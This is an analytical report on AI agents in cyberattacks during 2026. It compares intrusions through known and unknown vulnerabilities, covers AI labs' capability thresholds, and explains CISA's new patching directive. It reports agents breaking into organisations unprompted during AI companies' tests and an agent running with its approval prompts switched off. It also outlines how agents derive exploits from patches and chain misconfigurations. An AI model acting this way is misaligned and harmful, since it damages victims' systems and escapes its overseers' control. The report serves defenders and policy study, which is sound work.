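The campaign compromised at least 440 servers in 48 countries. GreyNoise could name only 395 of the organisations that the servers belonged to. Nearly half the servers were in education, probably because schools and universities are PaperCut's main customers.

The agents went from the empty workspace to the first victim in just under four hours. That is slower than the best laboratory times, but the agents were also collecting targets and building the practice network. The four days before the operator started mattered more to the victims. If owners patch half of the remaining servers every 30 days, about 91% are still unpatched after four days, so an IT department on a normal patching schedule would still have been exposed.

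Hundreds of agents did most of the work, using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek inside OpenAI's coding software, but a person was still in charge. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, from a second investigation, quotes notes the agents kept so later sessions could continue the work. One note describes a long scan as "interrupted by user", and another mentions material the user had requested.

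The same files show what the agents added to an ordinary scanner. On 1 September they sorted 291 unfinished targets by what had gone wrong. On 161, the attack had reached its last step but the expected result never appeared, and another 56 had rejected a change of settings. On 60 more, the exploit had worked but a later step had failed, so an unfinished target wasn't necessarily safe. The agents could then deal with each problem separately in the next round, and the software allowed up to 100 rounds. Blackpoint Cyber concludes that AI's biggest effect was a large saving in human work, "not a novel exploit technique".

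The campaign made much less progress inside its victims' networks. The agents stole credentials from 280 of the 440 servers and deeper system secrets from 147. They gained full control of the Windows domain, the system that manages an organisation's accounts and computers, at only 12 organisations. The operator didn't follow up on every victim, so this doesn't mean the agents failed 97% of the time. Each domain takeover took between 5 and 144 minutes.

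Some victims had never patched two Windows flaws from 2021. Others had left an administrator's credentials on the PaperCut server, where the agents could find them. A few had installed PaperCut on the machine that controls the domain, or had let it run with an administrator's account, so anyone who broke into PaperCut needed no further vulnerability. An intrusion could therefore begin with a flaw that had been public for less than a week and continue through one that had been public for five years, or through a bad configuration that no patch would have fixed.

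The operator did not fully control the agents. The target list was supposed to exclude 28 countries, including Russia and China, but 20 of the 440 compromised servers were in excluded countries. GreyNoise doesn't know why. Blackpoint Cyber found that the operator kept changing the exclusions during the campaign, which may explain some of these cases.

The agents in this campaign compromised all their victims after the PaperCut advisory, using an exploit they had worked out by comparing the patched software with the old version. It is the clearest case of agents doing large-scale damage through a known vulnerability. A yearly tally of zero-days would still include the PaperCut flaws, because somebody used them before the advisory.

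### Agents that live off patches and public exploits

About a week after that campaign began, GTIG was still saying that it hadn't seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used on real targets, but in November it described one. According to Riley, the system, called exploit_agent, was found on an exposed server and was connected to several AI models. It continually compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch announcement. When it found a likely flaw, it wrote and ran an exploit without human approval. The design fits GTIG's earlier suggestion that attackers may find it more efficient to have AI read patches than look for new flaws.

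It is less certain what exploit_agent achieved. The same server held data stolen from victims, but it also held scripts for guessing passwords, so the stolen data doesn't prove that the automatically written exploits worked. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered the logs of an agent that failed. On 7 May 2026 a Chinese-speaking operator gave it a task over a messaging app, and the logs contain no further instructions from him. The agent, which also used a DeepSeek model, first targeted a published flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications. It found 84 installations, but only one looked vulnerable, and the settings on that installation blocked the attack.

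The agent then looked for a better option. It surveyed ten families of products, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for popular new exploits, and chose one for n8n, a program that automates office tasks. It noted favorably that 258 people had starred the exploit. It sampled about 100 of 25,209 n8n systems in China and found three running vulnerable versions. None could be exploited, because the attack needed a form that outsiders could open without logging in.

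The operator had more success working by hand. He stole data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix networking equipment and ran commands on 11 installations of Marimo, a programming notebook. These were also published flaws. He maintained a news feed that collected vulnerability disclosures from 17 sources and used a DeepSeek model to pick out the exploitable ones.

Unit 42 argues that the agent narrowly failed and would have succeeded against targets with weaker settings. That is probably true, but counting unpatched machines still overstates what an agent can break into. According to the logs, the agent didn't break into any of the three n8n servers, although all of them lacked the patch. It's also mildly reassuring that the agent chose flaws by the popularity of their public exploits. Such an attacker is about the easiest kind to predict, since EPSS already takes public exploit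 code into account.

### Zero-days with an uncertain role for AI

The zero-day that criminals were preparing to use in May 2026 is the best evidence that attackers can use AI to find new vulnerabilities. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports with high confidence that a model helped find and exploit the flaw. The flaw was an exception a developer had written into the two-factor check, which trusted something it shouldn't have. Conventional testing tools look for crashes and mishandled input, so they tend to miss mistakes like this, where the code runs as written. A language model can detect that the exception contradicts the purpose of the check.

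The GTIG case is weaker evidence about intrusions. The exploit bypassed the second login step, so its users still needed a valid username and password for each victim. If the planned mass attack had gone ahead, every break-in would have used both a zero-day and a stolen or guessed password. GTIG also describes criminals developing the exploit with AI's help, not an agent using it.

For the PHP attacks of October 2026, by contrast, there is solid evidence of early exploitation but none that an agent was responsible. Much of the web is written in PHP, and two flaws in it, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, let outsiders run code on a server. The fix came out on 21 October. Moses, Amazon's security chief, reports that one of the company's decoys recorded an attempt on 17 October, when the flaws were supposed to be secret. The attempt came through a commercial anonymity service.

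OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that the details had leaked, and that OffSeq's decoys received the first suspicious request about 16 hours before the fix. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) counted 17 internet addresses that tried to exploit the flaws before their CVE entries appeared, and 1,187 by the end of the fifth day. So almost 99% of the addresses made their first attempts after the CVE entries appeared. But addresses are a poor measure of the number of attackers, because one operator can spread an attack over hundreds of them.

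Accounts differ on how widespread the later attacks were. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, writes that mass activity began shortly after the patches came out. CrowdSec saw no mass exploitation in the first five days, because no public exploit yet worked reliably against a normal PHP installation. Both can be right if many attackers tried and few succeeded. Some certainly did succeed. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports that hackers linked to China compromised 24 firewalls.

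An attack on a decoy system looks much the same whether a person, a script or an agent sent it. So the PHP flaws belong among the year's zero-days but can't be counted among those used by agents.

### Passwords, open doors and home-made software

In early 2026, somebody used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 of Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls in 55 countries. The devices' management pages were open to the internet and protected by weak passwords, with no second authentication factor. Attackers still scan the internet for a Fortinet flaw from 2018, but in a report on these break-ins, Moses wrote, "No exploitation of FortiGate vulnerabilities was observed" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026).

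Moses describes the attacker as unsophisticated and says AI let him exploit these basic gaps on a large scale. Because a person ran this campaign with AI help, it doesn't show how an autonomous agent would choose to get in. But the attacker broke into more machines than the PaperCut campaign did, without using any software flaw.

From late September 2026, many reports of attacks by agents involved ARTEX, an open-source system in which several agents carry out a penetration test, a trial break-in that the owner has agreed to. Criminals use it without permission. *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (Vehent, 2026) argues that the ARTEX campaigns needed neither the best models nor zero-days. They combined the free software with middling open-weight models to automate familiar techniques.

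Vehent's main example is harder to classify than that suggests. Seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches between late September and early October. The attackers found web services that returned sensitive data, then replaced one customer's identifier with another's and repeated the request in bulk. Nobody else ran those services, so the banks could not have learned of the problem from a CVE entry, and no vendor would have sent them a patch. But a service that gives one customer's data to another has a flaw by any ordinary definition, and the bank presumably didn't know about it.

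We could therefore class these breaches as attacks through unknown vulnerabilities, but it would be misleading to group them with a browser zero-day, which takes far more skill to find and works against millions of people. They are more like the flaw in the gym-booking system that let anyone cancel anyone else's reservation. Both support the prediction that agents will attack obscure software that skilled researchers never bothered to examine. Finding such mistakes never required very rare skills, but few people had the patience to test thousands of services for them.

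In *Agentic Attacks*, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) of the cloud security company Wiz describe how another ARTEX operator targeted more than a dozen organisations between late October and mid-November. They call the campaign ARTEX-Harvester. The agents tried stolen credentials, publicly readable storage, sign-up and password-reset pages, and login services, often several at once. At one target, the agents spread their requests over more than 220 internet addresses.

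In the one successful intrusion that McCarthy and Ramati describe in detail, the agents used stolen credentials to get into the victim's private code repositories. They then abused the cloud account's trust in the victim's software build system, collected more secrets from the account, and finally gained administrative control of a group of servers. Every step relied on overly broad permissions, so installing every available patch wouldn't have stopped the intrusion.

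Vehent relays a Microsoft report that Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, also used ARTEX in a supply-chain attack through an application from the software company ConnectWise. In such an attack, the intruder reaches victims through a supplier they trust, so they may have no flaw of their own to patch.

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), in which "Super Intelligence" means AI, generalises from more cases than any company has published. The FBI warns that AI-enabled attackers rapidly combine several minor misconfigurations to gain administrative control, and that they take over service accounts and access tokens. It also lists password guessing and the testing of stolen credentials. The warning dates from 5 December and covers campaigns since October. Many of these used ARTEX, so the warning may describe how one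 popular piece of software operates as much as how agents operate in general.

### Intrusions without a known beginning

Investigators sometimes discover an agent only after it is inside a network. In July 2026, *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (Hunt.io and Diachenko, 2026) described an agent exploring the ministry's network with its approval prompts switched off. The agent looked for ways to gain higher privileges and catalogued documents, including personnel records. The investigators found no sign that any documents had left the network, and they couldn't tell how the operator had first got in.

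For the later stages, the operator's files included exploit code for known vulnerabilities from 2017 and 2021. The agent also had a script that checked for Dirty Frag, the Linux flaws whose embargo had been broken two months earlier. Other scripts relied on default passwords. Finding code on an attacker's server shows only that the attacker intended to use it, so we can't say which of these methods worked.

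Check Point Research (2026) describes a breach of government records that is more useful for measuring autonomy. The operator typed 1,088 prompts, and the AI carried out 5,317 commands, or about five for each prompt. The attacker gained access to tax records, patient files and electoral systems, and Claude helped write exploits and plan the next steps. Much of the work was automated, but a person still stepped in after every five commands on average, so the AI had far less autonomy than an agent left to run overnight.

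Other operators did let their agents work unattended. CloudSEK found one who gave a fleet of agents orders over Telegram and left them to run whole intrusions, mostly against cryptocurrency businesses. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that another criminal's agents collected thousands of third-party credentials in that time. Speed and autonomy don't show how the agents got in, so neither case is evidence that agents mostly exploit known flaws or unknown ones.

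In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in an espionage campaign against roughly 30 organisations and had got into a small number of them. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. Claude looked for vulnerabilities, wrote its own exploit code and harvested credentials. Anthropic didn't name the vulnerabilities. As the PaperCut campaign shows, an agent that writes its own exploit may well be using a flaw that the vendor has already fixed.

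### Break-ins during AI companies' tests

No criminal chose the victims when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Claude models broke into three organisations, so these break-ins should be considered separately from the above. Google has disclosed incidents of the same kind.

These cases are the strongest evidence that agents can break into a real organisation without anyone telling them to, but they are poor evidence of which route attackers' agents usually take, because an agent tied to one target has to use whatever weakness that target has. Adding a handful of them to a tally of criminal attacks would make the tally less informative, whether or not the agents got in through known, unpatched vulnerabilities.

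The companies also have better evidence than almost any victim of a criminal attack has. They hold complete records of what their agents did, and in the Hugging Face case outside investigators examined the agents' reasoning.

### Who gets caught

Most of the detailed cases are known because an operator made a mistake. Researchers found the PaperCut files, exploit_agent and evidence of the Thai ministry intrusion on servers that anyone could browse. CloudSEK worked from a directory that the operator had left exposed. In Unit 42's case, the agent itself exposed the operator's entire home directory to the internet when it was asked for a file.

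ARTEX users are no more careful. Moses reports that ARTEX agents included their working notes about other attacks in requests to Amazon's decoys. McCarthy and Ramati found that agents labelled their traffic as penetration testing. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) also describes campaigns that used standard methods and left distinctive traces.

Operators who leave their servers open probably don't have the best exploits, so the campaigns researchers discover may underrepresent zero-days. Suppose agents carry out 100 campaigns in a year. Careless operators run 70 of them, using public flaws and stolen passwords, and researchers discover a fifth of those. Careful operators run the other 30 with zero-days, and researchers discover one in 50. On average, researchers would discover 14 campaigns that used public flaws or stolen passwords and fewer than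 one that used a zero-day, even though agents used zero-days in 30% of all campaigns.

Nobody knows the detection rates, but there are signs that the careful operators exist. Cisco Talos studied prompt logs from attackers' machines and found that less capable users got poor results from AI, while sophisticated ones were "assembling pipelines of zero-days to disclose or sell". A zero-day sold privately may be used months later by somebody else, with no trace of the AI that found it.

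Intrusions through known flaws and stolen passwords also go uncounted, because an agent that exploits a year-old flaw can look like an ordinary script, and one that logs in with a valid password and works slowly can look like an employee. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet. McCarthy and Ramati link 29 disclosed incidents to the recent wave of attacks by agents. The gap between those two numbers is so large that most attacks have probably never been written up, even though some of the panels must belong to legitimate testers and one operator can have several.

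The investigators' businesses also affect the sample. GreyNoise's sensors attract attacks on internet-facing software, so it finds exploits. Wiz protects cloud accounts, which attackers usually enter with stolen keys. If a company that specialised in phones had published as much about agents, the list of routes might be quite different.

Exposed servers do have an advantage over victims' reports because they preserve evidence of failed attacks. We know only from the logs of 7 May that an agent spent a session trying published exploits without success.

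The table leaves out the AI companies' test incidents and the two attacks on credentials and cryptocurrency whose way in is unclear.

| Case | Way in | Degree of autonomy | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperCut, August–September 2026 | Known flaws, four days after the advisory | High; a person set the goals and sometimes interrupted | Strong; two investigations and the operator's own files |
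| exploit_agent, reported November 2026 | Known flaws, worked out from patches | Complete, from patch to attack | Good for the design, weak for its successes |
| Langflow and n8n, May 2026 | Known flaws; every attempt failed | Complete after the first instruction | Strong; session logs |
| Citrix and Marimo, same operator | Known flaws | Low; the operator worked by hand | Strong |
| Two-factor bypass, May 2026 | Unknown flaw plus a valid password; no known victims | AI helped with development; no agent shown | Fairly good for AI's part, inferred from the code |
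| PHP flaws, October 2026 | Unknown at first, known from 21 October | No agent shown | Strong for the timing |
| FortiGate, January–February 2026 | No software flaw; open management pages and weak passwords | Low; a person with AI help | Strong; Amazon's investigation |
| South Korean finance, September–October 2026 | Unpublished flaws in the victims' own services | ARTEX agents; the human share is unclear | Moderate; compiled from press reports, with files from the operators' servers |
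| ARTEX-Harvester, October–November 2026 | No software flaw; stolen credentials | High; the human share is unclear | Good for one victim, mixed for the rest |
| Thai finance ministry, July 2026 | Unclear | High once inside | Strong for the agent's work, none for the entry |
| Government records, reported spring 2026 | Unclear | Medium; one prompt for about five commands | Good for autonomy |
| Espionage with Claude, November 2025 | Vulnerabilities that Anthropic didn't name, and harvested credentials | High; 80 to 90% of the work | Moderate; Anthropic's own account |

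## Whether the most damaging attacks need unknown vulnerabilities

The documented break-ins by agents have been small by historical standards. The PaperCut campaign compromised at least 440 servers, which comes to $440 million of damage at a generous guess of $1 million per server. The White House estimated that NotPetya, a destructive worm that Russian military hackers released in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage, or 23 times as much. If attacks on that scale need unknown vulnerabilities, agents could use known ones for nearly all their break-ins and still do most of their damage in one attack through an unknown one.

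### Seven large attacks

None of these attacks involved an AI agent, but they show which routes have led to serious damage.

| Attack | Way in | Timing relative to the patch | Estimated damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | Known Windows flaw | 59 days after | Hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Tampered software update, then known Windows flaws and stolen passwords | 105 days after | About $10 billion |
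| Equifax, 2017 | Known flaw in a web application | 67 days after | Data on about 147 million people; over $1 billion in company costs |
| Stuxnet, found in 2010 | Mostly zero-days, carried in on USB sticks | Before | About 1,000 uranium centrifuges |
| Microsoft Exchange, 2021 | Zero-days, then n-days | From two months before to weeks after | At least 30,000 US organisations; no agreed total |
| MOVEit, 2023 | Zero-day | 4 days before | Over 2,700 organisations and about 95 million people; no agreed total |
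| SolarWinds, 2020 | Compromised supplier | No patch to miss | About 18,000 customers received the back door; spies followed up at roughly 100 companies and nine US agencies |

The WannaCry and Equifax attacks needed only known vulnerabilities. Britain's National Audit Office found that most of the health service computers infected by WannaCry ran a supported version of Windows for which Microsoft had already released a patch. At Equifax, a credit-reporting company, the US Government Accountability Office found that someone had located the vulnerability and run test commands three days after the fix came out. The data theft began about two months later, in May, and went unnoticed for eleven weeks.

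WannaCry also relied partly on secret research. The US National Security Agency had found the Windows flaw and kept it to itself for years, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked the agency's exploit a month after Microsoft's patch. The criminals needed the leak because few people could have written such an exploit, but today an agent might build one from the patch.

NotPetya is harder to classify. The attackers compromised the maker of a Ukrainian tax program and used a software update to get NotPetya into companies. It then spread by exploiting two related Windows flaws, one of which WannaCry had also used, and by taking passwords from the memory of infected machines. One unpatched computer could therefore expose a whole network of patched ones. Better patching would have prevented much, but not all, of the damage.

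Patching couldn't have protected most of MOVEit's victims. MOVEit is a file-transfer product, like the invented Quayside, and a criminal group called Clop stole from its users over a holiday weekend, just before the vendor released a fix. Russian spies got into the build system of SolarWinds, which makes network management software, and put a back door in its official updates, so customers who updated promptly were more likely to receive it.

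Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, sabotaged an Iranian enrichment plant that wasn't connected to the internet. It used four Windows flaws that Microsoft hadn't patched, although a Polish magazine had described one of them the year before. It also used one that Microsoft had patched in 2008.

The Exchange attacks began as espionage against email servers. The security company Volexity dated the first ones to early January 2021, and Microsoft released patches on 2 March. ESET, another security company, counted at least ten hacking groups using the flaws by 10 March. Several had started in the days just before the patch, so knowledge of the flaws had probably begun to spread among attackers before Microsoft disclosed them. Ransomware followed within about a week of the patch. Installing the patch didn't remove intruders who were already inside, and in April the FBI got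 court permission to delete their back doors from hundreds of servers.

Adding up the damage by route would be misleading. Known flaws would appear to account for nearly all of it, mostly because the only three attacks with usable dollar estimates relied at least partly on known flaws, and nobody has put a credible price on stolen government emails or a delayed nuclear programme. These seven attacks are also famous cases rather than a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often the worst attacks need unknown vulnerabilities, though they are enough to show that not all of them do.

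Some very costly attacks needed neither a known nor an unknown vulnerability. In 2024 criminals used a stolen password to break into Change Healthcare, which processes a large share of American medical claims. The remote-access system they used did not require a second authentication factor. The company's owner put the cost at about $3 billion, more than most estimates for the Equifax breach.

### How speed narrows the difference

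A zero-day can do more damage than an n-day because nobody has patched it yet. If owners again patch half of the remaining vulnerable Quayside servers every 30 days, a worm released before the patch can reach nearly four times as many vulnerable servers as one released 59 days after it. WannaCry began spreading 59 days after Microsoft released the patch for the vulnerability it used.

But about 98% of the servers are still vulnerable to a worm released one day after the patch, so a fast attacker loses few targets by waiting for the vendor to reveal the flaw. Agents that can turn a patch into an exploit within hours therefore make known vulnerabilities much more suitable for large attacks, even if the agents never discover a new one.

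An exploit's reliability also matters. Cheng and colleagues note that an attacker may get only one attempt at a target, so an exploit that works half the time is much less useful than one that nearly always works. For a 2023 flaw in Chrome's V8 engine, the publicly known exploits depended on luck. Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time, using a plan that two human experts had discussed and dismissed as too complex.

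Zero-days keep a large advantage over known vulnerabilities in two situations. The first is when software is patched quickly. If a browser updates itself so that half of the remaining unpatched copies are fixed every two days, only a quarter are still vulnerable after four days. The second is when an attacker needs to go unnoticed for a long time. A spy who wants to read someone's email for a year needs the flaw to stay secret, because its publication prompts defenders to look for intruders. An attacker who wants to wreck as many servers as possible in one afternoon has much less need for secrecy.

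### The argument about hardened targets

The strongest case for discovery concerns attacks that haven't happened yet. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The worst attacks would hit systems such as power grids, weapons or the software that most of the world's computers share.
2. Because the stakes are so high, the people who run these systems patch them quickly or keep them off the internet.
3. Published flaws are therefore of little use against them.
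4. So an attacker needs new flaws, and until now only a few governments could find enough of them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, warns that one person who could find and exploit flaws in all software could cause a catastrophe, including through attacks on military or industrial systems. It also says that novel operations generally pose the most serious threat because they are "unpredictable and scarce".

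The argument works well for targets that really are hardened. An attacker with only last year's exploits can do little against a fully updated phone or a large cloud provider's core systems. Stuxnet's developers wouldn't have used so many zero-days if they had expected known vulnerabilities to be enough.

The second premise is the weak one, because a critical system can be poorly defended. Britain's National Audit Office reported in January 2025 that an assessment of 58 critical government systems had found significant gaps in their protection. It also said the government didn't know how vulnerable at least 228 of its outdated systems were. In the same year the US Government Accountability Office studied 11 federal systems that most needed replacing and found that seven were running with known vulnerabilities. Those 11 were chosen because they were in bad shape, so the proportion can't be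 generalized to all federal systems, but agencies still depended on the 11.

Industrial equipment isn't much better. Claroty, which sells security for such equipment, examined nearly a million industrial devices at 270 organisations in 2025. About 12% had a vulnerability that attackers are known to have exploited, and 40% of the organisations had connected some of these devices to the internet insecurely. Operators often can't restart a machine that runs a factory or a water plant to install an update, and some devices no longer receive updates.

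In 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers after getting in through phishing and stolen passwords. The US government and its allies warned in 2024 that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had broken into American energy, water and transport networks and stayed in some for at least five years. The group often used public exploits for known flaws in routers, firewalls and VPN gateways, though it could also find zero-days. Known vulnerabilities have therefore been enough to break into many critical systems.

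Breaking into the network is only part of such an attack. Triton, malicious software found at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, interfered with the controllers that shut the plant down in an emergency. The attackers used an unknown flaw in those controllers after they had worked their way through the plant's network. An attack can need a zero-day only at its last and most dangerous step. Stuxnet's developers also had to know in detail how Iran ran its centrifuges, and they could not have learned this from a list of software flaws.

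The argument about hardened targets therefore supports only the conclusion that discovering unknown vulnerabilities matters most for attacks on important, well-protected systems and for final steps that involve specialised equipment. Many important systems are poorly protected, and nobody has a good estimate of how much of the possible damage lies in each group.

### What AI companies count as dangerous

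AI companies' safety frameworks set capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before the company applies stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body, found that nearly every member company treats the discovery of zero-days as a major marker. Several companies' thresholds also require that the target be well protected. Meta's first cyber threshold gives "fully patched" as an example of how well the victim's network should be defended.

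The same report recommends studying past catastrophes and gives NotPetya as an example. A threshold limited to fully patched networks would probably exclude a worm that relied on missing patches to spread, but NotPetya is a less clear case because it also used stolen passwords.

OpenAI defines two levels of cyber capability, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the work of finding and exploiting useful flaws. It reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a single high-level instruction.

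Under the framework, a High model needs strong safeguards before release, but OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

A model that only exploited known flaws on neglected servers would be hard to classify as Critical, however many servers it broke into. It should still qualify as High, because the two automated activities in the definition are only examples and the general phrase about scaling covers mass exploitation. OpenAI's stated concern at this level is also about the volume of existing kinds of attack. But the definition is open to interpretation. OpenAI later explained High in a post on cyber resilience, describing zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or meaningful help with "complex, stealthy" intrusions. The PaperCut campaign, a fast mass attack through published flaws, fits neither description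 well.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, called the framework's High threshold vague and said that Critical sounded extremely high. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) later said, on 7 August, that the company couldn't rule out Critical capability in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, having rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. The evidence for Astra's rating covered both known vulnerabilities and zero-days that the model found in hardened software.

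OpenAI released Astra despite the rating, but delayed parts of its development and release, strengthened the safeguards, and limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around those safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI may change its thresholds. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing a new version of the framework.

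Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), by contrast, has a single cyber level, which a model reaches if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The definition doesn't mention zero-days or hardened targets, so a model that helps attackers exploit old flaws on a mass scale could reach it if the expected damage were large enough. Google has also introduced lower levels for harm that is significant but not severe, though none covers cyberattacks. The first version of the framework, from Google DeepMind (2024), did have a level for models that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly protected organisations, which is much closer to what the PaperCut operator's agents did.

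The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no cyber threshold. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and one for automated research. An earlier Anthropic definition, which the Frontier Model Forum lists, covered models that could automate sophisticated destructive attacks, and its first example was "discovering novel zero-day exploit chains". Anthropic now assesses cyber offence under a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet a Californian law. Anthropic says this framework sorts capabilities into tiers.

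Anthropic has treated the risk as serious despite the missing threshold, as its restrictions on Mythos Preview showed. *Anthropic's August 2026 risk report* (2026), a commentary on one of the company's regular assessments, argues that cyber offence drove more of the changes in that assessment than anything else, although it had no chapter or rating of its own. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, Anthropic described the cyber danger as large-scale vulnerability discovery when it proposed a law on frontier AI. Its product safeguards go beyond discovery. Anthropic blocks its public Claude Fable 5 model from writing exploits, partly because attackers can sometimes build them from public reports and patches.

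### Large attacks and many small ones

OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. None of the seven attacks above came close. NotPetya reached a twentieth of $200 billion, the lowest reading of that definition. The company may be right to plan for unprecedented harm, but such a high threshold excludes a lot of ordinary damage. At a generous guess of $440 million each, it would take about 455 campaigns like the PaperCut one to reach $200 billion.

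It is unsettled whether those 455 campaigns should count together. OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk require harm that people feel immediately or can't remedy, which fits a single disaster better than a year of break-ins, though OpenAI doesn't say that the damage must come from one attack. The Frontier Model Forum lists as an open question how to treat cumulative help, where a model makes many novice attackers somewhat more capable, as opposed to help with one large attack.

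So a model could enable extensive exploitation of known vulnerabilities without reaching a threshold based on discovery, such as OpenAI's Critical level. In practice this gap is smaller for the leading models, because the skills that help them exploit old flaws tend to help them find new ones, and because OpenAI has applied High safeguards since February 2026. It is larger for models whose developers lack such safeguards. According to the critical commentary on OpenAI's framework, cyber misuse is relatively low-stakes as long as a company can withdraw a model once people clearly misuse it. But the PaperCut operator's agents ran on a DeepSeek model, and nobody can withdraw open weights that attackers have already downloaded.

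## What defenders should put first

In June 2026 CISA, the US cyber defence agency, changed the rules for patching federal computers. TechTarget's *What CISA's new remediation directive means for CISOs* reports that Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, named AI as the main reason. Agencies must now plan to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days, but they can leave many others until the next major upgrade. This is a reasonable way to ration scarce staff. But a patching rule can't help until a patch exists, so defenders also have to decide how much to spend on measures that need no patch and on finding flaws before attackers do.

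### Four questions about every flaw

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) is a binding operational directive, an order that federal civilian agencies must obey by law. It exempts national security systems and some military and intelligence systems. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, explains that contractors have to comply only if their contracts require it, though agencies must review those contracts. For each flaw on each machine, an agency answers four questions:

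- Exposure. Can outsiders reach the machine over the internet?
- Known exploitation. Is the flaw on CISA's KEV list?
- Automation. Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Impact. Does the attack give total control of the machine, or only partial control?

InfusionPoints' *CISA BOD 26-04* reproduces the directive's table, which sets a deadline for each of the 16 combinations of answers. It boils down to five lines if "yes" on impact means total control:

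| Answers | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Yes to three or four questions | 3 days |
| Yes to two | 14 days, or 60 if the two are automation and impact |
| Yes to known exploitation only | 14 days |
| Yes to exposure only, or to automation only | 60 days |
| Yes to impact only, or to none | Next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild |

Under the old rule, agencies had 14 days to fix recent CVEs on CISA's list and six months to fix older ones, regardless of where the machine was or what the flaw let an attacker do, according to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026). Butera told reporters that CISA chose a three-day deadline over a 24-hour one because it thought agencies could meet it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026).

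If a flaw with a three-day deadline is on the KEV list and gives an attacker total control, the agency must also check whether somebody has already broken in. In its guidance, CISA asks staff to identify the affected machines within two hours of the listing, save evidence such as the contents of memory before patching, and finish a report within 72 hours. Checking for a break-in matters most for former zero-days, because a patch doesn't remove an intruder who got in before it was installed.

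CISA gives two AI-related reasons for its directive. The directive warns that attackers' use of AI "may further narrow the time defenders have to react" after a patch comes out. In a blog post quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, Butera and his colleague Jonathan Spring add that AI is helping both researchers and attackers find flaws much faster. The first reason is also the argument that known vulnerabilities are the main threat. Faster discovery also means more zero-days, but the directive mainly addresses the extra patches that follow.

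### A print server and an office document

The PaperCut flaws of August 2026 are an example of an urgent case. Suppose an agency ran PaperCut on a server that outsiders could reach. Attackers' agents automated the whole attack, and it let them run programs on the server without logging in, which probably counts as total control. That makes three yeses, so the agency would have three days even if CISA hadn't yet listed the flaws. The directive's deadlines weren't mandatory yet, but an agency that followed them from 27 August, when PaperCut published its advisory, would have finished by 30 August, one day before the agents' first break-in.

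The agency can wait until the next major upgrade to fix, for example, a flaw in the office program LibreOffice, even though a malicious document could exploit it to give an attacker total control of a laptop. Outsiders can't reach the laptop directly, and CISA hasn't listed the flaw. The attacker also has to persuade somebody to open the document, so presumably can't automate every step. If attackers start using the flaw and CISA lists it, the deadline becomes 14 days.

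Agents could affect the automation question most. An agent can write a convincing email, answer the recipient's questions and try again with someone else. If agencies had to assume attackers could automate everything, the deferral category would disappear, because both combinations in it would move to 60 days. That would undo much of the directive's benefit, since in CISA's analysis of one large agency, more than 60% of vulnerability instances could wait for an upgrade and only 1% needed fixing in three days.

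Even one per cent can be a lot of work, since an agency with 500,000 instances would have to fix 5,000 of them in three days. CyberScoop reports that Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV list at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and is "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

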